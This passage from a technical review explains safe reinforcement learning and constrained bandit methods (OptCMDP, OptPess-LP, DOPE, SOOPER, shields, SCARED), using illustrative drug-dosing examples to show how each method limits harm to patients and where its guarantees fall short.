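The floor applies to the running total, so gains for some people can offset losses for others. Suppose 80 patients do well on a new treatment and average 0.6, for a total of 48 units. The next 20 patients, who might all have poor kidney function, could then get no benefit, and the total would still be above the floor of 45. Early success makes this more likely, because it raises the total further above the floor and so allows riskier experiments later.

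### Floors for each person

*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) applies the floor to each user in each round. In the example, every patient would have to receive a treatment with an expected benefit of at least 0.45, and gains for other patients or in other rounds could not make up for a shortfall. The paper's main illustration is a group of farmers who try new seeds or fertilisers over several seasons, with a control treatment as the baseline. Each farmer can weigh the outcomes differently, for instance valuing a stable yield over a high one.

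The baseline here is a random mixture of treatments. At least one treatment in the mixture must do as well as the average, so an acceptable choice always exists. But the algorithm has to learn which treatment that is, so it sometimes chooses one that falls below the floor. The expected number of violations grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and slowly with time.

The method allows conditions such as the weather to drift between seasons, but it assumes they change only how variable the results are, not the average effect of a treatment. Das and colleagues suggest measuring each treatment's advantage over a control plot on the same farm. This removes the effect of a drought that lowers both yields equally, but it doesn't help when a fertiliser works only in wet years. Their experiments used synthetic data.

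Even when a treatment policy must meet a minimum expected benefit, an individual patient can do worse than they would have on standard care. Nobody observes how a patient given a different treatment would have done on standard care. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) addresses this problem with conformal prediction, which builds intervals from the errors of past predictions without assuming a particular distribution.

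The method splits the records of patients on standard care into two parts. A model fitted to the first part predicts the outcomes in the second, and its errors show how much better than predicted patients sometimes do. Suppose the model predicts that standard care would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and 99% of past patients did at most 8 points better than predicted. The upper bound on the patient's unseen outcome under standard care is then a drop of 18 points. If the clinic tolerates a result 5 points worse than standard care, the new drug has to lower blood pressure by at least 13 points. A drop of 12 counts as a violation, even though standard care would probably have lowered it by only 10.

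This bound feeds into the version of SafeOpt that limits the share of violations. The bound itself fails with probability ε, so the program has to aim for a stricter limit than the clinic's α:

$$\alpha'=\frac{\alpha-\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

With α = 5% and ε = 1%, the stricter limit is about 4%. If the constraint contained four estimated outcomes with the same ε, the limit would be only about 1%. The harm rates discussed earlier depend on how a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are correlated, but this method doesn't need to estimate that correlation. The tradeoff is that its intervals are wide when patients vary a lot, and it may then return to standard care most of the time.

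The old records must also resemble the new patients. If a hospital's patients are older than those in the records, the method gives more weight to errors on older patients, but wrong weights weaken the guarantee. When the population keeps changing, Avery and colleagues give every second patient standard care to keep the records up to date, which halves the number who can benefit from a better treatment.

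Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator, where both outcomes are known, and on film ratings from five test users. In both tests, the violation rate stayed below the allowed limit. A comparison algorithm that knew the unseen outcomes came closer to the limit, so part of the method's caution came from having to estimate them. They say that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine. The rate doesn't reflect how much worse a patient does than under standard care, or whether all the violations occur in the same group.

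## Treatment over time with limits on accumulated harm

A dose can pass every safety check described so far and still harm the patient later, for example by leaving the kidneys weaker at the next visit. A Markov decision process can account for this delayed harm, which the methods of the last two sections cannot do because they treat each decision as a separate problem.

Suppose treatment consists of two visits and every patient starts out stable. At each visit, a stable patient gets either a half dose, with a benefit of 0.5 and a toxicity of 0.05, or a full dose, with a benefit of 1 and a toxicity of 0.1. A quarter of the patients who get the full dose at the first visit develop kidney damage before the second. The damage adds 0.8 to their toxicity, and they get no drug and no benefit at the second visit.

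| Dose at first visit | Dose at second visit, if stable | Expected total benefit | Expected total toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Half | Full | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| Full | Half | 1.375 | 0.3375 |
| Full | Full | 1.75 | 0.375 |

At the first visit, the full dose looks only 0.05 more toxic than the half dose. But if stable patients get a full dose at the second visit, the larger first dose adds 0.225 over the whole course, mostly through damage that appears later. The clinic cannot avoid the extra 0.8 once the damage has occurred, so it has to act while the patient still looks well.

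The clinic also has to learn the probability $p$ that the damage occurs. Two full doses have an expected total toxicity of $0.2+0.7p$. Two cases among the first 20 patients suggest that $p$ is 10%, which gives an expected total of 0.27. But if the data are also compatible with 30%, the expected total could be 0.41. Knowing the toxicity of each dose exactly would not remove this uncertainty, which is about the dynamics.

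### Planning with visit frequencies

The constrained Markov decision process from the first section limits the expected total cost of a course of treatment to τ. Here the course has $H$ visits, and later visits are not discounted.

Without a limit on accumulated toxicity, a program can work backwards from the last visit and pick the best action in each state. With a limit, this fails because whether a patient can have a full dose now depends on how much toxicity the policy allows in other states and at other visits.

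Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, use a solution that goes back to Altman. Instead of choosing actions directly, the program chooses visit frequencies. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the share of all patients who are in state $s$ at visit $h$ and receive action $a$. With $r_h(s,a)$ and $c_h(s,a)$ for the expected reward and cost of that action, total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so the problem becomes a linear program:

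$$\begin{aligned}\max_q\;&\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\;&\sum_{h,s,a}q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le\tau,\\ &\sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}p_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for } h\ge 2,\\ &\sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mu(s),\qquad q_h(s,a)\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

The third line requires the share of patients in each state to equal the share who moved there after the previous visit. In the last line, $\mu$ is the distribution of patients' starting states. Dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by the total share of patients in state $s$ gives the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ there.

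In the example with τ = 0.24, the best solution gives the full dose at the first visit to 40% of patients and the half dose to 60%. A quarter of the first group, 10% of all patients, then have kidney damage, and the other 90% get a full dose at the second visit. The total toxicity is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.24 and the total benefit is 1.6. The best policy within the limit that doesn't use randomisation starts everyone on the half dose and has a benefit of 1.5.

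Because the limit covers only the average, each patient with kidney damage can accumulate a toxicity of 0.9, almost four times τ.

### A price on harm

The linear program has a variable for every combination of visit, state and action, which makes it very expensive for large problems. The Lagrangian form avoids it by putting a price λ on cost. Write $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and cost of policy π. The program looks for a policy that maximises

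$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi)-\tau\big).$$

For a fixed λ this is an ordinary problem with a single reward, and the program can again work backwards from the last visit. It then adjusts the price according to how far the cost was from the limit, with a step size η:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(V_c(\pi)-\tau)\}.$$

In the example, the full first dose adds 0.25 to the benefit and 0.225 to the toxicity, so it is worthwhile when λ is below 0.25/0.225 ≈ 1.11. The first seven rounds, starting from λ = 0 with η = 10 and known dynamics, are as follows.

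| Round | Price λ | First dose | Expected toxicity | Difference from 0.24 | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Full | 0.375 | +0.135 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.35 | Half | 0.150 | −0.090 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | Full | 0.375 | +0.135 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1.80 | Half | 0.150 | −0.090 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | Full | 0.375 | +0.135 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 2.25 | Half | 0.150 | −0.090 | 1.35 |
| 7 | 1.35 | Half | 0.150 | −0.090 | 0.45 |

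From round 2, the penalty on toxicity repeats every five rounds, and patients get the full first dose in two of the five. Averaged over the cycle, toxicity is exactly 0.24 and benefit is 1.6, as in the linear program. But patients treated in those two rounds face an expected toxicity 56% above the limit. A smaller step would keep the penalty closer to 1.11, but treatment would still alternate between the two policies, because at any other penalty one of them is better than every mixture.

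*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) notes that such oscillation occurs in practice. When it does, the total violation depends on how researchers count it. Over the five rounds, the differences from the limit sum to zero, but the positive differences alone sum to 0.27, and that sum grows with every cycle. Efroni and colleagues could bound the sum of positive differences for their linear-programming algorithms, but only the sum of all differences for their Lagrangian ones. They left open whether Lagrangian methods can do better.

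A variant in Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, tightens the limit to $\tau-\epsilon_k$ for the $k$-th patient, with a margin $\epsilon_k$ that shrinks over time. With high probability, the summed difference then stays below a constant however many patients there are. The clinic needs to know that a policy with a given expected cost below $\tau$ exists, but not which policy it is. The bound still allows excess toxicity in early patients if later ones stay far enough below the limit.

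### OptCMDP, OptPess-LP and DOPE

When the dynamics are unknown, the clinic has to explore. The three algorithms here treat patients one after another, with each patient's course of treatment called an episode. Before each new patient, they update their estimates of reward, cost and transition probabilities from the records and solve a linear program for the next policy. They differ mainly in how they handle uncertainty about cost.

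OptCMDP, from Efroni and colleagues, plans optimistically, using the highest plausible rewards, the lowest plausible costs and the most favourable plausible transition probabilities. The best policy therefore remains a candidate in every round, and the algorithm needs no baseline policy. If the data are compatible with any damage probability from 0 to 30%, OptCMDP uses 0. It then predicts a toxicity of 0.20 for two full doses and gives them to everyone, although the true toxicity is 0.375.

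The share of patients on the full first dose falls only when the lower end of the range rises. When the lower end is 15%, 58% of patients receive the full first dose and the true expected toxicity is 0.28. Under OptCMDP, expected toxicity therefore starts above the limit and falls towards it. Regret and the sum of positive violations both grow roughly as $\sqrt K$ for $K$ patients, so the average excess per patient shrinks as more patients are treated, but early patients bear most of the excess.

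OptPess-LP, the main algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, approaches the limit from below. The clinic must know a baseline policy with an expected total cost $c_0$ below τ. The program plans with the estimated transition probabilities and adds a margin to every estimated cost:

$$(1+HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}}.$$

$S$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of earlier patients who received the same action in the same state at the same visit, and $Z$ is a logarithmic term. Most of the margin allows for errors in the transition probabilities, because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect the harm at every later visit. In the two-visit example, a program that planned for a damage probability of 30%, the worst plausible value, could give the full first dose to at most 35% of patients, with a true expected toxicity of 0.23.

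At first, the margins are so large that even the baseline policy may appear to break the limit. OptPess-LP uses the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below $(\tau+c_0)/2$. After that, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a pessimistic cost of at most τ. The reward bonus is much larger than the cost margin, for the same reason as in Pacchiano and colleagues' bandit algorithm.

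With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode has an expected cost above τ, and for large $K$ the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. "Large" is a strong condition here. Take a modest problem with 12 monthly visits, 10 states, 4 treatments, τ = 2, $c_0$ = 1 and δ = 0.05. If the baseline spreads patients evenly over the states, the formula keeps the program on the baseline for about three billion patients.

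*DOPE* (2021), short for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration", reduces the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$. It is optimistic about both reward and dynamics and pessimistic about cost, and it uses the baseline policy for a fixed number of initial episodes. The cost margin has to be large enough that the padded cost is at least the true cost whichever plausible dynamics the program selects. Otherwise, the program could plan with a damage probability of zero, as OptCMDP does, and the optimism about dynamics could undo the pessimism about cost.

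Yu and colleagues found a small flaw in that margin. The proof requires that the margin never grow as data accumulate, but the original formula allows it to. They give a simple correction and then derive a tighter margin for a new version, DOPE+. The original margin is calculated as if an error at any visit could do the most damage possible over the rest of the course. DOPE+ instead bounds the total variance over the course, which reduces the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$, or about 3.5 for 12 visits.

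If the gap between τ and the baseline's cost grows in proportion to $H$, this bound has the best possible dependence on the number of visits. But the new margin also has a term with a constant of 10,000. In the problem with 12 visits and 10 states, this term alone exceeds the largest possible cost of a visit until more than 100 billion patients have had the same treatment in the same state at the same visit. These bounds describe how regret grows in the very long run, and a clinic couldn't use them to plan a trial.

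### Patient context and the ACCORD study

OptCMDP, OptPess-LP and DOPE learn one set of dynamics, rewards and costs for everyone. They can account for a patient's fixed characteristics only by including them in the state, which multiplies the number of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Information*, a 2025 preprint by Cao, Keyvanshokooh and Liu, describes COPS (Contextual Optimistic-Pessimistic Safe exploration), which adds context explicitly. The code for the experiments is public.

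| Algorithm | Optimistic about | Pessimistic about | Use of baseline policy | Violations | Regret for large $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Reward, cost and dynamics | Nothing | None | Total grows as $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| OptPess-LP | Reward | Cost, with a margin for the dynamics | Until its pessimistic cost is below $(\tau+c_0)/2$ | None, with high probability | $\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}$ |
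| DOPE | Reward and dynamics | Cost, with a margin for the dynamics | Fixed number of initial episodes | None, with high probability | $\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^2AK}$ |
| COPS | Reward, judging by its name | Cost, judging by its name | No rule in the code's documentation | No theorem in the documentation | No theorem in the documentation |

The main experiment uses data from ACCORD, a large trial in people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. These patients often need drugs for both blood pressure and blood sugar. The aim is to lower cardiovascular risk while limiting systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two standard readings) and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar).

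According to the documentation, Cao, Keyvanshokooh and Liu fitted three kinds of model to the full dataset and treated them as the truth:

- A logistic regression predicts cardiovascular risk from the patient's context, current state and treatment.
- Linear regressions predict systolic pressure and HbA1c from context and treatment.
- Observed frequencies supply the transition probabilities, as in the code for DOPE.

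In this set-up, context seems to change the predicted benefit and harm of a treatment but not the probabilities of moving between states. Modi and Tewari, who set no limit on harm, also let context change those probabilities, using a type of regression that keeps them adding up to one. The set-up's regressions for blood pressure and HbA1c also leave out the patient's current state, so unless the context contains recent readings, they predict the same HbA1c for two otherwise similar patients whose diabetes has developed differently since the trial began.

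All learning takes place in this simulator, where COPS's regression model has the right form. It might not have that advantage with real patients. The code also runs OptCMDP, OptPess-LP and DOPE on models without context, so their regret is the loss relative to the best policy that ignores context. Comparing it directly with COPS's regret could mislead. According to the documentation, users should expect OptCMDP to violate constraints, and OptPess-LP to violate none but have regret that keeps growing linearly. The OptPess-LP results would be consistent with an algorithm that is still using its baseline policy.

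A second program compares COPS with the clinicians in the trial. It starts each simulated patient from a real patient's context and first recorded state. COPS then chooses one series of treatments, and the clinicians' choices come from the records. Eventually the simulated patient enters a state that the real patient was not in at that point, so the records contain no matching decision. The program then uses a nearest-neighbour model to choose a treatment based on what clinicians did in similar cases.

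The clinicians in this comparison are therefore partly modelled, and the simulator predicts the outcomes for both them and COPS. COPS also plans with this simulator, whereas the clinicians treated real people without it. They may have acted on symptoms or side effects that the simulator leaves out, and choices made for those reasons can only look like mistakes in the simulation.

The code also switches off the confidence bounds on the transition probabilities for this comparison. The comparison therefore tests the policy COPS would use after it finished learning, rather than the cautious policy it uses while learning. Even a large advantage over the clinicians would not be evidence of how safe patients are during learning. The documentation gives no result figures for either experiment.

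### Safety in every episode with linear models

Ten states are far too few to describe a real patient, and the linear programs above become impractical as the number of states grows. The usual workaround is to describe each combination of state and action by $d$ numerical features and assume that rewards, costs and transitions are linear in them. Before 2025, the best algorithm for this setting broke the limit by a total that grew as $\sqrt K$, and its computing time grew as $K^H$, which is $10^{48}$ for 10,000 patients with 12 visits.

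Kitamura and colleagues gave the first method that enforces the limit in every episode with a practical amount of computation. Their policy chooses actions at random, favouring those that score higher on a combination of optimistic reward estimates and pessimistic safety estimates. A single number sets the balance between the two, and the program finds a suitable value by repeatedly halving an interval. The method falls back on a known safe policy by the rule described earlier. Its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states.

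The regret bound grows as $d^{2.5}H^4\sqrt K$ divided by the slack. For 12 visits, $H^4$ is about 20,700, compared with about 500 for the corresponding factor in DOPE+, so the method is more general but has a much weaker guarantee over long courses. Other linear methods apply the limit at each step. Kitamura and colleagues consider this too strict for cases such as a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a moment as long as its battery doesn't run out. For a drug that is dangerous at a high concentration, a limit at each step would be more appropriate.

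### Neural-network policies

A neural network can base its decisions on hundreds of measurements or on images, without anyone having to list the possible states or choose suitable features. Most methods for training such policies under a limit on harm use a penalty, weighted by a number λ. The program tries the current policy, changes the network slightly to increase reward minus λ times harm, and adjusts λ. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues use this approach for automated insulin delivery and describe the result as satisfying the constraint in expectation, meaning on average.

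Lagrangian training gives no protection while the network is learning. In the two-visit example, the penalty rose only after the first policy had exceeded the limit. Efroni and colleagues note that these methods may eventually reach the right policy but give no guarantees about the policies they use during training. This may be acceptable in a simulator, where no real patients are harmed. The final policy still needs a separate check, because an average of 0.24 over the last few rounds can include a value of 0.375 in the last one.

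Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, was an early attempt to respect the limit during training too. It allows only small changes to the policy, and at each update it calculates the penalty weights from scratch instead of adjusting the old ones. Efroni and colleagues compare it to the bandit algorithms that experiment only as far as a baseline allows, except that here the latest policy becomes the next baseline. Liu, Zhou and colleagues point out that guarantees on regret or total violations are rare for this family of methods.

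COX-Q, a more recent method, addresses two causes of safety violations in algorithms that reuse data from earlier policies. Reusing data reduces the number of new trials, which matters when each trial involves a patient or a car. But these algorithms often explore without accounting for harm, and they tend to underestimate accumulated harm. This underestimation arises partly because choosing actions with low estimated harm favours those whose harm has been underestimated by chance.

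Li, Spaan and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, present COX-Q, which changes both how an agent explores and how it estimates accumulated cost. When the direction that increases reward also increases cost, COX-Q adjusts the exploratory action to resolve the conflict. It also limits how far exploration may depart from the current policy, based on the cost incurred during training. It estimates a distribution of accumulated cost, which makes the cost estimates more stable and provides a measure of uncertainty. They report controlled costs during data collection and competitive safety afterwards in tests on speed limits, navigation and simulated driving. These results are experimental evidence that the cost limit can hold during learning, but COX-Q does not have the high-probability guarantee of OptPess-LP or DOPE.

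### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove a guarantee for the learning period and also provide a neural-network version of their algorithm, SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from old records, which the paper calls a prior policy and which has the role of a baseline. The learned policy proposes each action, and SOOPER allows it only if

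$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t)<\tau.$$

The first term is the discounted cost so far. $\bar Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action now and following the cautious policy from then on. Suppose there is no discounting, τ is 0.24, and a patient has already accumulated a cost of 0.12. If the proposed dose followed by the standard protocol would add at most 0.10, the patient gets the dose. If it might add 0.15, SOOPER uses the protocol instead.

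SOOPER trains the learned policy in a model of the environment built from the data so far. A simulated course ends whenever the check would have rejected an action, and the learned policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have collected from that point. Training therefore favours avoiding the fallback if the learned policy can safely do better. Bonuses for uncertain situations also steer it towards collecting data that reduce the uncertainty and so enlarge the range of permitted actions. SOOPER never has to solve a constrained problem in the model, so standard training methods work.

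Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is at most τ in every episode. They also bound the cumulative regret. Some earlier methods with a safety guarantee first expanded the safe set without regard to reward, so their guarantees on reward covered only the final policy, and earlier policies could perform very poorly.

The proof requires a cautious policy that causes no more harm than the best policy, whichever state they start from. It also assumes normally distributed noise and known limits on how sharply the dynamics can vary, including the bound $B$ that Fiedler and colleagues criticised in SafeOpt. The neural-network version instead measures uncertainty by how much several networks disagree. If they are all wrong in the same way, as they may be for a type of patient missing from the data, a harmful action can pass the check.

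A check on each action can also be stricter than the original limit. In the two-visit example, suppose the cautious policy gives half doses at both visits. A full first dose followed by a half dose has an expected toxicity of 0.3375, which is above the limit of 0.24, so SOOPER would block a full first dose for every patient, even with perfect knowledge. Its benefit would be 1.5, compared with 1.6 for the best lottery. Many clinicians would probably still prefer SOOPER's choice, since the lottery exposes some patients to an expected toxicity of 0.375. The example does not meet the paper's smoothness assumptions, because the kidney damage is abrupt.

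The experiments all involved machines. In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy under slightly wrong dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five, and its final reward was at least as high as that of any other method that also did so. The test generally averaged total cost over 128 runs, so single runs may have exceeded the limit. Two of the three comparison methods, including Lagrangian training, have no safety guarantee during learning.

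SOOPER was also trained on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout training.

Someone can put the car back at the start between attempts. A clinic gets a similar fresh start with each new patient, but not when it learns from a single patient over years, because nobody can return that patient to an earlier state of health. Wendl and colleagues name learning without such resets as an open problem.

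The car also had the same dynamics in every attempt, whereas the next patient may respond differently from all earlier ones. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met their safety limits in training often broke them on new patients. A shield, which uses a learned model of blood sugar to block doses it predicts to be unsafe, restored safety across algorithms and patient groups in these simulations.

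## People whose relevant traits are hidden or change

Two patients with identical test results can react very differently to the same dose. In the diabetes simulations of *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, patients differed in how strongly they responded to insulin and how fast they absorbed it, and the policies could observe neither trait. COPS and other algorithms that read the context from a patient's records can't help if those records lack the trait that safety depends on. A program then has to infer the trait from the patient's responses, so it must start treatment before it can determine what is safe.

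Suppose a standard dose causes an adverse reaction in 20% of treatments for most patients, but in 60% for the one patient in ten who is unusually sensitive. The highest permitted risk is 30%. For a patient whose sensitivity is unknown, the risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%. The dose therefore meets the limit, although a sensitive patient faces twice the permitted risk.

The result of each treatment changes the odds that the patient is sensitive. A reaction is three times as likely in a sensitive patient (60% against 20%), so it triples the odds. The absence of a reaction is half as likely (40% against 80%), so it halves them.

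| Responses so far | Odds of being sensitive | Probability | Risk at the next standard dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None observed | 1 to 9 | 10% | 24% |
| One treatment, with a reaction | 1 to 3 | 25% | 30% |
| Two treatments, both with a reaction | 1 to 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Two treatments, one with a reaction | 1 to 6 | 14% | 26% |
| Two treatments, no reaction | 1 to 36 | 3% | 21% |

The program withdraws the standard dose only after two reactions. Of the sensitive patients, 16% have no reaction to either treatment, and the program raises its estimate of the probability that they are ordinary.

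A more cautious clinic could withhold the standard dose until it is at least 95% sure that a patient is ordinary. Two standard doses without a reaction would be enough evidence, but the clinic wants to avoid giving them. A tenth of the dose is safe for both types, with reaction rates of 2% and 6%, but the clinic would need 18 treatments at that dose without a reaction to reach 95%.

### Identifying the type before acting

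*Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) studies this problem with a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Before each trial, someone attaches one of two weights to the pole, or none. The weight determines which controller settings are safe, but the program receives only a photograph of it.

The program estimates the probability of each context from the photograph and calculates a bound on the error of that estimate. It accepts a context if the probability minus the error bound is above a chosen level, $p_{\text{safe}}$. Otherwise, it runs an identification experiment, in which it moves the pendulum with a controller known to be safe for every weight and compares the motion with stored recordings. If no recording is similar enough, it treats the weight as a new context. Once the program has a context, SafeOpt chooses the settings to try next. Each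 identification experiment also provides a labelled photograph, so the program needs fewer of these experiments over time.

Baumann and Schön prove a minimum probability that a trial is safe. This minimum is the product of $p_{\text{safe}}$ and three other probabilities: that SafeOpt's own guarantee holds, that the classifier's error bound is correct, and that an identification experiment finds the right context. If $p_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.8, as in their simulations, and the other three are each 95%, the minimum is only 0.8 × 0.95³ ≈ 69%. It is this low because the proof counts every wrong identification as unsafe. If all four are 99%, the minimum rises to 96%, but the program has to run more identification experiments.

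In simulation, the method had no failures in 1,000 rounds, whereas SafeOpt without information about the context had 55. Identifying the context before every round also prevented all failures but doubled the experiment time. In tests on a real pendulum, the pole never fell. Even after 312 photographs, though, the classifier could make only some decisions with more than 70% confidence, and only for one of the two weights.

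The clinical equivalent of an identification experiment is a test dose. It must be safe for every type of patient, and their responses must differ enough to tell the types apart. Baumann and Schön note that a setting that is safe in every context may perform arbitrarily badly. For example, it may make a robot barely move. Poor performance is acceptable in a short experiment, but a seriously ill patient may not have time for 18 weak doses.

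### Shields

A shield, also called a safety filter, checks each action just before it takes effect:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A model predicts what would follow.
3. A test compares the prediction with the safety limit, usually with a margin for error.
4. If the action passes, it goes ahead. If it fails, a fallback action replaces it.

One example of a shield is SOOPER's check on accumulated cost, which can trigger a return to a cautious policy. A shield is separate from the policy, so a clinic can update the shield's model of a patient without retraining the policy.

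In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that a shield need not interfere with learning or lower the reward a policy can eventually reach, although engineers often assume it does. Their perfect filter changes an action only if the action could lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. A policy trained and used with this filter can earn as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails. The filter leaves every safe action available, so the program can still learn the best safe policy. It also replaces every unsafe action, so no unsafe policy can earn more.

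Oh and colleagues therefore recommend training and deploying a policy with the most permissive safety filter available. Their theorem holds only if the filter is perfect, the starting state is safe and the dynamics do not change. It gives no upper limit on how long learning takes.

They tested two imperfect substitutes on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car stopped safely. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a neural network to judge safety directly and had some violations, though fewer than either of two methods without a filter. With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as without one.

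The first filter works because a stopped car is safe indefinitely. Few treatments have an equivalent safe state, since a drug can keep acting after the last dose and an untreated disease can get worse. When a trait is hidden, the shield also has to learn about the individual. In the dosing example, a shield designed for ordinary patients would allow the standard dose for sensitive ones, while a shield designed for sensitive patients would block it for the 90% who could take it.

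### Shields that learn about the individual

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a medical example in which each policy trained on one virtual patient and then treated nine others. For seven of the eight algorithms, the share of time with blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL was 8 to 13 percentage points lower for the new patients than for the training patient, for example 77% compared with 87%. The eighth kept the training patient in range only 37% of the time.

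The paper's shield predicts blood sugar with a model that contains several typical response curves. It fits the weights of these curves to the patient's recent readings, which takes one least-squares calculation and no retraining. What the shield does next depends on the current blood sugar:

| Blood sugar (mg/dL) | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | Block all insulin and recommend carbohydrates |
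| 60 to 80 | No predictive check; the policy decides |
| 80 or above | Predict the effect of the policy's most likely proposals, and make those that would leave the safe range less likely |

In the top range, the shield allows an action only if predicted blood sugar stays above 80, which is 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If there is a 95% probability that the model overestimates blood sugar by at most 10, an allowed action keeps the patient above 70 with at least 95% probability.

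The working shield is weaker than this theorem might suggest; it makes dangerous actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. It also skips the predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small prediction errors there led to repeated, unnecessary carbohydrate recommendations. A patient in that range is already close to or below the limit and depends on the original policy.

The shield helped most in simulated type 2 patients with an insulin pump, raising time in range by about 14 points in the two best cases. In type 1 diabetes, it added 3 to 8 points for six algorithms and nothing for the other two. Among type 2 patients without a pump, it made blood sugar more variable under three of the algorithms. It could do little for the worst policy because it chooses among actions the policy proposes. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made matters worse because large insulin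 corrections caused low blood sugar, which triggered extra meals and new highs. The authors warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the predictive shield's forecasts wrong.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, apply a similar idea to robots whose mass, friction and other properties are hidden. Their model predicts the next state as

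$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_i b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t),$$

where the functions $g_i$ come from earlier training and the program keeps refitting the weights $b_i$ to the robot's recent movements. These weights also go to the policy as a description of the current robot.

At each step near a hazard, the shield predicts the result of several proposed actions. It subtracts a margin from each predicted safety score (for instance, the distance to an obstacle), and the margin grows when recent predictions have been poor. It then picks at random among the highest-scoring actions that pass the safety test. If none passes, it takes the one with the best score.

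Kwon and colleagues bound the long-run share of unsafe steps by $\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin and $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. With δ = 2%, the bound is 2% if a safe action is always available, but 11.8% if $\bar\epsilon$ is 0.1. The theorem doesn't give a value for $\bar\epsilon$. Because the bound covers a long-run average, most of the unsafe steps could come early, when the shield has the least data on the robot.

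In simulated tasks with hidden properties outside the training range, the shield and a training method that discourages harmful actions together balanced reward and safety better than six existing algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true values of the hidden properties. The shield checked actions in 7% to 29% of steps and did not eliminate violations.

Updating a shield can also disrupt a policy that has adapted to the old one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rebuilds its shield from a model that improves during training. In most test environments, violations were about as frequent as with a shield built from the true model. In some environments, however, reward dropped after an update and recovered only as the policy adjusted. The learned shield was also generally more cautious, which can slow its improvement because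 the program collects no data on the states the shield blocks.

### Adapting from the running history

A neural network can also learn to adapt without an explicit model of the hidden trait. In-context reinforcement learning trains the network on many different tasks and gives it a running history of its actions and their results as input. On a new task, its parameters stay fixed, but its choices change as the history grows. In the dosing example, the network could learn to lower the dose after two reactions without anyone defining a "sensitive" type.

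*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety limit. Its method, SCARED, requires the expected total cost of every episode to stay within a budget, including the first episode on a new task. The network also receives the remaining budget as input, so the user can adjust how cautious it is without retraining.

Training uses a price on harm, as in the Lagrangian methods of the previous section. A separate price for each episode made training unstable. A single ordinary price would penalise episodes that already comply. SCARED uses one price but charges it only on costs above the budget. With $G(\tau_k)$ for the reward of episode $k$, $g_k(\pi)$ for the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the budget, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ for replacing negative values with zero, the policy maximises

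$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k G(\tau_k)\Big]-\lambda\sum_k\big[g_k(\pi)\big]_+.$$

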